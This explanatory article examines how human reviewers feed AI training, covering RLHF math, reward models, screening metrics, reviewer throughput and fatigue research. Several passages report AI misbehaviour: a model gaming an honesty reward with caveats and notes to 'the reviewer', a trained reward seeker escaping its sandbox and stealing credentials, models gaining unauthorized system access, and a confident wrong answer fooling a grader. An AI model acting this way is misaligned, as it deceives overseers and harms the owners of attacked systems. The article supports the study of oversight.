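# Limits of human review in AI training: throughput, fatigue and choosing which cases people see

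## Where human judgment enters the training of a model

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Human judgment enters in the next stage, post-training, when the developer turns that text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in its public *model training notice* that the model produces several responses to one prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A reviewer may be a paid contractor, an expert in some field or a member of the developer's staff. Each judgment a reviewer records, such as "answer A is better" or "this sentence is inaccurate", is a label.

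The standard way to train a model on reviewers' labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps, which developers repeat: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model that imitates the reviewers' judgments, and optimizing the main model against that reward model with reinforcement learning.

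### How a comparison changes a model

Preference training usually starts with a model already trained on good example answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual next steps, in which the developer samples prompts, the model writes a pair of answers to each, and a reviewer marks the one they prefer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces let the reviewer express a strong or weak preference (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but training typically uses only which answer they chose. Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong.

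The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy reflection of the two strengths. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

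P(reviewer prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, so a score on its own has no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy. Developers should judge it by how well it predicts comparisons held back from its training, whether its probabilities are realistic, and how the model trained on it behaves.

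Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that the choices reviewers made become more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. Each label pulls on the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected option, which is 0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B. A surprising label therefore pulls almost three times as hard as an expected one. This helps when the reviewer noticed something the reward model had not learned, but a mistaken click gets the same weight.

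Some labeling errors average out over many labels. If reviewers prefer A to B in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If careless mistakes lower that share to 70%, the difference shrinks to about 0.85, which is a weaker signal but still favors the better answer. If a misconception common among reviewers lowers it to 40%, the difference becomes about −0.4, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and more labels of the same kind would only make that estimate more certain.

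In the last step, the main model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the answer has become. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. Nobody reads most of these answers. The reward model applies the patterns in reviewers' labels, including their mistakes, to far more answers than they judged.

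### Four jobs, and what a mistake costs in each

The pipeline above depends on people to supply labels. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages outside workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Errors that many reviewers share do more harm than a single wrong label, which is only one among many. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints, who can end up preferring evasive answers with little substance. A reward model fitted to their labels passes that preference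 on to the model being trained.

People also check AI raters, which are models that label outputs in place of a person. The developer runs the AI rater on cases that have gold labels, which someone has made carefully enough for the developer to treat as correct, and counts the matches. A human mistake has a larger effect here, because a few hundred gold labels may determine whether a rater goes on to label millions of cases. Suppose a rater matches 180 of 200 gold labels on a yes-or-no question, for an apparent accuracy of 90%. If 10 of the gold labels are wrong, the rater's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, and the developer might reject a good rater or use a poor one.

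A third kind of work has grown with reinforcement learning on long tasks such as programming. The model attempts a task in a training environment, which consists of the task, the software the model acts in and the rule that scores the result. Each attempt is a training episode. People, helped by AI monitors, read episodes for bad behavior, especially reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Training continues to reward whatever they miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before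 the model had learned this. If the problem had gone unnoticed for longer, Anthropic would presumably have had to discard more. A false alarm does less harm, since it mainly takes up the time needed to investigate it.

Reviewers can also approve or reject environments before a model trains in them. Each decision has high stakes because a flaw in one environment affects every episode the model runs there. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that its automated checks flagged. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for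 longer.

Wrong approvals can let hackable environments into training, and one experiment shows the harm such environments can do. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks in the same simulations. Because all 80 environments were hackable, the model had much more exposure than a few wrong approvals would cause in an ordinary run, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm that smaller exposure would do. The damage may also be hard to catch later, since the model appeared well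 behaved in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy.

### Measuring whether reviewers and screens get it right

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the truth or, in practice, the gold labels. It is a sensible measure when the possible answers are about equally common, as in comparisons where either answer may win. For rare problems it misleads badly. Take 10,000 training episodes, of which 100 contain a reward hack, and an automatic screen with these (invented) results:

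| | Reward hack | No reward hack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The screen is right in 9,782 cases, an accuracy of 97.8%. A screen that never flagged anything would be right in 9,900, or 99%.

Three other quantities describe the situation better. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are true problems, here 1%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity, is the share of true problems that the screen flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true problems, here 80 of 278, or 29%. A person who reads the flagged cases will therefore find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten.

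Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes contain a hack, the same screen, with its 80% catch rate and 2% rate of false alarms on clean episodes, flags 800 hacks and 180 clean episodes, and precision rises to 82%. So a precision figure from a test set with many problems does not carry over to real training data, where problems are rarer.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of a key component of the company's training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue in training. It missed some, including one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. The 90% figure is close to a catch rate, but it measures the share of kinds of hack detected rather than the share of bad episodes caught. A test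 on known hacks also cannot measure the monitor's precision.

All of these measures need someone to know the right answer. Where gold labels are missing, teams often fall back on agreement, the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same label. Raw agreement flatters reviewers when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 answers for factual problems:

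| | Reviewer 2: problem | Reviewer 2: no problem | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer 1: problem | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1: no problem | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them says "no problem" 90% of the time, so two people labeling at random at those rates would both say it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and would both say "problem" in another 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far reviewers get beyond that:

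kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the reviewers had agreed on 45 problems and 45 clean answers and split on the other ten as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Kappa is lower in the first table because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them thought had a problem.

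Even a perfect kappa doesn't guarantee accuracy. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The reviewers saw two-dimensional images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. In a hypothetical set of 100 clips with 40 real grasps, 30 fake ones and 30 obvious misses, two attentive reviewers would both mark the same 70 clips as successes. They would agree on every clip, giving a kappa of 1, but their accuracy would be only 70%. Adding a third reviewer who sees the same images would not expose the error, and neither would testing the reward model on comparisons held back from its training, because those comparisons contain the same mistake. A second camera angle would help, as would a reviewer with access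 to the object's actual position.

Better evidence of that sort takes time, and all four jobs compete for the same reviewers. No developer can have people carefully read every output and episode, so someone has to decide which cases people see, who judges them, and how thoroughly. Triage means choosing the cases automatically. Coverage is the share of all cases that people review, and depth is the time or number of independent reviewers that each reviewed case receives. With 100 hours of reviewer time, a team can give 1,000 episodes six minutes each or 100 episodes an hour each. The better choice depends on how common the problems are, how hard they are to see, and how well the triage works, and finding out any of these also takes reviewer time.

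## How many cases reviewers can judge

Throughput is the number of judgments that reviewers complete per hour. It determines how many cases a workforce can cover:

cases covered = reviewers × hours per reviewer × judgments per hour ÷ judgments per case

The formula divides by judgments per case because developers often collect several independent labels for each case and take the majority answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports about 25 judgments an hour among people who checked single sentences against web sources. At that rate, with five judgments per case, each hour of reviewer time covers five cases. A million cases take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. To get the labels within six weeks, a developer would need more than 800 people.

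*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant. At that rate, having three raters score each of 100 conversations a week takes about 35 hours, nearly one full-time job. A thousand conversations a week would require nearly nine full-time raters, and the paper proposes using AI judges for most of the work instead.

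### Published speeds

Speed depends mainly on how much a reviewer has to read and check before deciding. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students judged whether models' answers matched known correct answers. Each gave 3,600 labels in about six hours, or about one every six seconds. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers also compared answers with references, but they estimated that each one took about six minutes. Their references were expert answers of roughly 150 to 400 words, and they rated on a five-point scale how faithfully the model's answer preserved the content.

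Times for comparing two answers vary just as widely. Annotators took 45 seconds on average in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025). In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) recorded 419 seconds for long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked finished pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

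Expert time is also expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected about 3,070 expert judgments in 242 hours, or about 13 an hour, and valued that time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment.

People take even longer to review transcripts of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) spent about 40 minutes marking the errors in one transcript of a programming task, and four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, brought the total to two hours. Length is a large part of the problem. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one run takes more than three hours to read. The *SearchAuditor* annotators therefore started from passages that an AI model had picked out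 as likely errors.

Some teams still have people review every case. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to draft labels for 1,794 coding runs containing more than 63,000 steps, and two people then reviewed each complete run. Other teams have people review only some cases. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, assembled 10,919 agent transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them, or about 25%.

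Long transcripts can also increase the number of judgments each case needs. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the step where a failed run first went decisively wrong. The runs averaged 156 steps, and pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Two experts then had to review the disagreements.

Good preparation can make reviewers faster. In *AgentHop* (2026), seven reviewers checked 1,078 test items about scientific papers at a median of 88 seconds each, using sheets on which an AI model had already broken each item into claims. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared different aids for 18 graduate students judging changes to AI agents. The students took a median of 95 seconds when they saw only the change and 61 seconds when they also had automatically generated tests. With the tests, they also agreed with one another more often,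 accepted fewer bad changes and rejected fewer good ones.

The table shows how much work 10,000 cases would take at some of these speeds, with one judgment per case. It also includes a slower kind of voice review from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), in which reviewers traced every speech-recognition error and counted how many turns the assistant took to recover.

| Task | Judgments per hour | Hours for 10,000 cases | Source |
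| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match an answer to a known result | 600 | 17 | *Flaw or Artifact?* |
| Choose between two answers | 80 | 126 | *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* |
| Check a test item with an AI-prepared sheet | 37 | 270 | *AgentHop* |
| Fact-check a sentence | 25 | 400 | Jain and colleagues |
| Choose between two long answers | 8.6 | 1,160 | CH-Wang and colleagues |
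| Trace errors in a voice conversation | 2 | 5,000 | *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* |
| Mark errors in a programming transcript, before verification | 1.5 | 6,700 | *TRAIL* |
| Compare professional work | under 1 | over 10,000 | *GDPval* |

These rates are probably higher than reviewers would average over a normal working day. CH-Wang and colleagues dropped unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks, and the *AgentHop* figure assumes full engagement. The studies also used students, online workers and invited experts, so the contractors who label data for the largest models may work at quite different speeds.

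### How many people do the work

Figures from Mercor give a rough idea of the size of the workforce that produces and judges training data. The company, which recruits professionals for this work, says about 30,000 of them use its platform each week, according to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026). TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* gives a figure of more than five million experts, but this counts everyone in the company's network, whether or not they are working. The Next Web's figures for Anthropic, about 50,000 people with platform access and 133 million contractor chats, don't include hours worked either.

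Mercor's finances allow a crude estimate of those hours. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That is about $410 million over 26 weeks. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in one job advertisement that the 凤凰网 feature mentions, this would buy about 350,000 hours a week, or 12 hours for each of 30,000 people. The true number is probably lower, since doctors and lawyers presumably earn more. The hours also include much work other than judging. On one project in the feature, several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria.

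Even if all 350,000 hours went to review, reviewers making 25 judgments an hour, with five judgments per sentence, would cover 1.75 million sentences a week. If they reviewed agent transcripts at two hours each, they would cover only 175,000 episodes a week. A training run that attempts each of 1,000 tasks 16 times before each model update (an invented but modest example) would produce about that many episodes in 11 updates.

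### Why cases wait

The capacity formula gives totals, so it can balance over a week while individual cases still wait for hours. Cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait in a simple setting with one reviewer, where cases arrive at random, review times also vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival:

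mean wait before review = load / (cases the reviewer can finish per hour × (1 − load))

Load is the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the reviewer can finish them. If a reviewer can finish 20 cases an hour and 16 arrive, the load is 80% and the mean wait is 0.8 / (20 × 0.2) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. If 19 arrive, the load is 95% and the mean wait is 0.95 / (20 × 0.05) = 0.95 hours, or 57 minutes. Three more cases an hour make the wait almost five times as long because the reviewer's spare time for clearing a backlog falls from an average of 12 minutes an hour to three.

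The backlog keeps growing when cases arrive faster than reviewers can judge them. If a team can judge 20 cases an hour and 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two cases every hour and reaches about 80 by the end of a 40-hour week, which is four hours of work. A team that keeps every reviewer fully busy will have long queues, even if its total capacity looks sufficient.

Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. If ten such reviewers draw from one queue and 190 cases arrive each hour, the load is still 95%, but the mean wait drops to about five minutes because each case can go to whoever is free first. Cases that need a particular expert don't benefit from this. Cases can also arrive in bursts during training, for instance when a new version of the model finishes a batch of tests, and this makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

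### What delay costs, and how far reward models help

A label describes the output of one version of a model, and training keeps changing the model, so a late label may describe behavior the model no longer shows. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their writing patterns. Suppose reviewers compare answers from a version that pads its answers, but by the time the labels come back, training has fixed the padding and made the model overconfident. Those labels discourage padding, which is no longer a problem, and may contain no information about the overconfidence.

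In the schedules Lambert describes, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, and a typical contract might run for six weeks. Teams spend part of the first weeks on calibration and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. They have to book reviewers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Labels often become stale if a team can't feed them straight into its training pipeline.

When people are looking for reward hacking, a delay also adds to the training that the developer may have to discard.

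A reward model eases the shortage by reusing each label. If a developer trains one on 100,000 human comparisons and then uses it to score 10 million answers, it produces 100 scores for each comparison. The scores also arrive immediately.

A reward model can stand in for reviewers as long as new answers resemble the ones they labeled. If reviewers saw answers with up to three citations, all genuine, and preferred those with more, the reward model may learn to add a point per citation. If the main model later produces answers with 12 citations, most of them invented, the reward model may score them very highly, though no reviewer has judged anything like them.

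Optimization makes such errors worse because it favors answers with high scores. Suppose 100 equally good answers have scores with random, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as they might for familiar kinds of answer, the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 0.5 points on average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as it might be for unfamiliar kinds, the top answer is overrated by about 5 points. Training then pushes the main model toward whatever the reward model overrates most. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this, but to correct the reward model, the developer needs reviewers to label the new kind of answer.

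Reviewers can also provide more information per hour. CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark the passages they liked and disliked while comparing two answers, which took 455 seconds instead of 419, or 9% longer. An AI model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, which could turn a single comparison into about ten training pairs. People rated the model trained on the rewrites above one trained on ordinary comparisons, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time on the usual Elo scale (a rating system from chess). The experiment used a small model with 8 billion parameters. The extra pairs also depended on the AI's rewrites being improvements, and no person checked them one by one.

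### When review can't keep up

If cases arrive faster than people can judge them, a developer can let some through unreviewed or hold them back. Anthropic held some back in summer 2026. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built an automated classifier to watch for similar behavior. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but Anthropic said some high-risk environments would stay paused until people could review them, and others were waiting for an updated classifier.

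A pause stops the model from learning in an environment that nobody has checked, but it slows training. Pausing is far more practical for environments than for episodes because there are far fewer environments to review. Anthropic didn't say how many environments were waiting or how long each review would take, so the size of its shortage is unclear.

Software companies have already tried on a large scale to raise reviewers' throughput by giving them AI tools. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The developers review colleagues' code changes, which are often written with AI, and the median respondent spends 6 to 10 hours a week on this. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the volume had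 become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. In the survey, 35% said they reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time.

At the company, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and most of those users thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But none of the four measures of AI use and exposure that Newman and colleagues tested was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16.

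This doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try them. One interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing could have filled eight hours a day. The survey also recorded how hard people found it to keep up, not how many changes they reviewed. But the tools do create work. Among respondents who dealt with AI-generated comments, 89% checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time.

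Apart from the AI tools, the strategy respondents most often ranked among their two most helpful was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Authors then do some of the checking, so fewer avoidable problems reach the queue.

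## Fatigue, and why reviewers miss rare problems

Throughput counts judgments regardless of their quality, which can change over an hour, a working day or a project lasting months. People tend to attribute any decline to fatigue, a word that covers several changes with different causes and remedies.

Fatigue, in the narrow sense, means that a reviewer's judgment gets worse with time spent on the task. A tired reviewer is still trying but is worse at telling good cases from bad ones, and rest helps. A reviewer on autopilot has stopped judging each case and repeats a habitual answer. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of problems when they are rare. It depends on the mix of cases, so it can affect even a fully rested reviewer. A lasting shift in mood or standards changes what a reviewer counts as good, and a weekend off doesn't undo it. Practice, by contrast, can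 make reviewers faster and more accurate as they learn the guidelines and the usual errors.

Most of these changes can produce the same falling accuracy curve, so a team needs more detailed data to tell them apart:

| Change | Pattern in the labels | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | Misses, false alarms or both increase with time since the last rest | Spread gold-labeled cases randomly through a session and compare results before and after a break |
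| Autopilot | The same label comes in long runs, and hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Compare the runs with those that the correct labels would produce in the same order |
| Low-prevalence effect | Misses increase while false alarms decrease | Change the share of problems and keep the session length fixed |
| Lasting shift | The same case gets a different label weeks later, even after rest | Have reviewers relabel old cases |
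| Practice | Errors and time per case both fall, and the gain is still there the next day | Follow new reviewers on gold-labeled cases from their first day |

Random case order matters when measuring fatigue because if reviewers leave the hardest cases until last, accuracy will drop late in the session even if nobody is tired. Speed alone is a poor measure of fatigue because people get faster with practice, but also when they respond automatically or give up on a search too early.

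### Three annotators over seven batches

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in a project that lasted about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, marked the sentiment of 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training they worked through seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. (These are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing would spread evenly over the available labels.)

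Runs of identical labels also grew longer. They averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels during training and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches, with a consistent rise for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of autopilot, but the change is small. About 15% of tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An attentive person labeling that mix in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive, the same attentive person's runs would average 1.9.

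The students' labeling speed didn't predict their agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speedup came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute, kappa was 0.98. When more than a day separated them, it was 0.65. This is hard to interpret because other things changed as the gaps grew. The students finished the early batches promptly, but the fifth coincided with tests and deadlines, and the last dragged on toward the end of the semester, with an average gap of over 20 days. Kappa had also already fallen to 0.80 for gaps between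 one minute and one hour, too short a time for anyone's standards to drift much. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together, where they could talk even though the software hid their labels from one another.

A study of three students at one university can't show how annotators in general change over time. It also had no gold labels, so it measured agreement, not accuracy. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. If one student had gradually become stricter about that boundary, agreement would have fallen in two of the three pairs, even if everyone had stayed alert. Asking the students to relabel part of the first batch at the end would have helped separate such a shift from tiredness.

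### The rater-state hypothesis

A shift in standards would be especially harmful in preference data if many reviewers shared it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material all day, may cause such a shift. They hypothesize that raters under this strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to advice.

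They use invented numbers to show how this could reach a model. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a more measured one. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often, the overall preference for it rises from 50% to 53%. The score difference in the reward model then rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can amplify this difference. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a β of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the comforting answer relative to the measured one by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. As with other errors that reviewers share, collecting more labels or testing on held-back comparisons from the same raters would not expose the shift.

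Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of this in preference raters. Most of what is known about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content, which only companies with records of individual raters can test. They also predict that affected models will be unusually validating when users write about grief or loneliness, but not when they ask neutral questions. Their planned pilot study, on three training stages of an open model, would check whether their measures of validating language are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused the pattern. For now, the hypothesis justifies keeping records of what each rater has been reading, but it doesn't yet justify discarding labels.

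### What happens to radiologists

Radiology has much better data on tired reviewers, because radiologists judge large numbers of images and biopsies or later examinations show whether they were right. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

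Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review several experiments by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues. In one, 40 readers (20 radiologists and 20 trainees) looked for fractures in 60 cases, once before and once after a day of clinical work. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852, meaning that when a case with a fracture was paired with one without, they ranked the two wrongly 11.5% of the time before work and 14.8% after. In a search for nodules in chest scans, trainees' scores fell from 79% to 75%, while experienced radiologists showed no drop. A third comparison, on major fractures in patients with multiple injuries, found no difference between 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours and 20 who hadn't (0.945 and 0.944).

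Night work had a larger effect. Twelve radiologists reading bone images had an accuracy of 0.926 during a normal day and 0.806 after an overnight shift, although lost sleep and the time of night may have mattered more than time on the task. Records from everyday practice also show more errors late in long shifts. Among trainees working more than ten hours in a row, serious discrepancies between the first and final reports rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies.

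People can feel tired without becoming less accurate. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) had 45 breast-screening readers each spend nearly two hours examining 40 cases with tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. Readers who had no break reported more fatigue than those who did (44 against 33 on a 100-point scale) and blinked for longer, but both groups were 87% accurate, though they came mostly from different hospitals. In the group without a break, the median share of cancers caught fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second. That drop wasn't statistically significant, and with only 19 cancers in the set it amounts to about one extra miss for a typical reader. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023) also found that blinks grew longer over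 40 cases while accuracy didn't change. Their 23 readers were part of the same wider trial and had short pauses about every 40 minutes.

Longer sessions may be different. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalyzed six earlier reading studies, two of which they combined:

| Session | Change in catch rate | Change in share of normal cases cleared |
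| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone x-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest x-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | +3 points (not significant) |

Readers in the three longest sessions either missed more or raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The large drop for CT scans came from a study that limited the time for each case, and earlier research suggests that performance declines faster under such demanding conditions. Readers of 27 mammograms improved, perhaps through practice. None of the original studies set out to measure changes within a session, and the reanalysis didn't correct for the number of statistical tests, so the individual figures are uncertain.

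The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed 360 experts in their normal work as they read mammograms from more than a million women in England. They worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. Their cancer detection rate didn't measurably change over as many as 200 consecutive cases. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

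The data came from a randomized trial. Two experts read every woman's mammograms, and in half of the trial they went through each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell over the session for both experts, so the fall wasn't just because the women at the end of a batch were healthier. Reversing the order for one expert made no difference to the number of cancers found. If both had been missing more cancers late in the batch, reading in opposite orders should have helped, because they would have been tired for different cases.

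A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases of a session, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls per thousand women. That study had no comparable check on the order of cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became less willing to recall women as a session went on, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because of where readers there had set their threshold for recall.

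These studies give a developer more reason to worry about the end of a ten-hour shift than about the second hour of work. They also show that reviewers can change how they answer during a session without getting worse at telling cases apart.

### Why expecting few problems leads to misses

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell problems from clean cases and the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before reporting a problem. Suppose each case gives the reviewer a numerical impression of how suspicious it is. Clean cases average 0 and problems average d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags any case above a threshold k. A larger d′ means the reviewer is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Raising k reduces false alarms and increases misses without changing that ability.

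If p is the prevalence of problems, the threshold that minimizes the total cost of errors is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats both errors as equally costly.

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Problems missed | False alarms on clean cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
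| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

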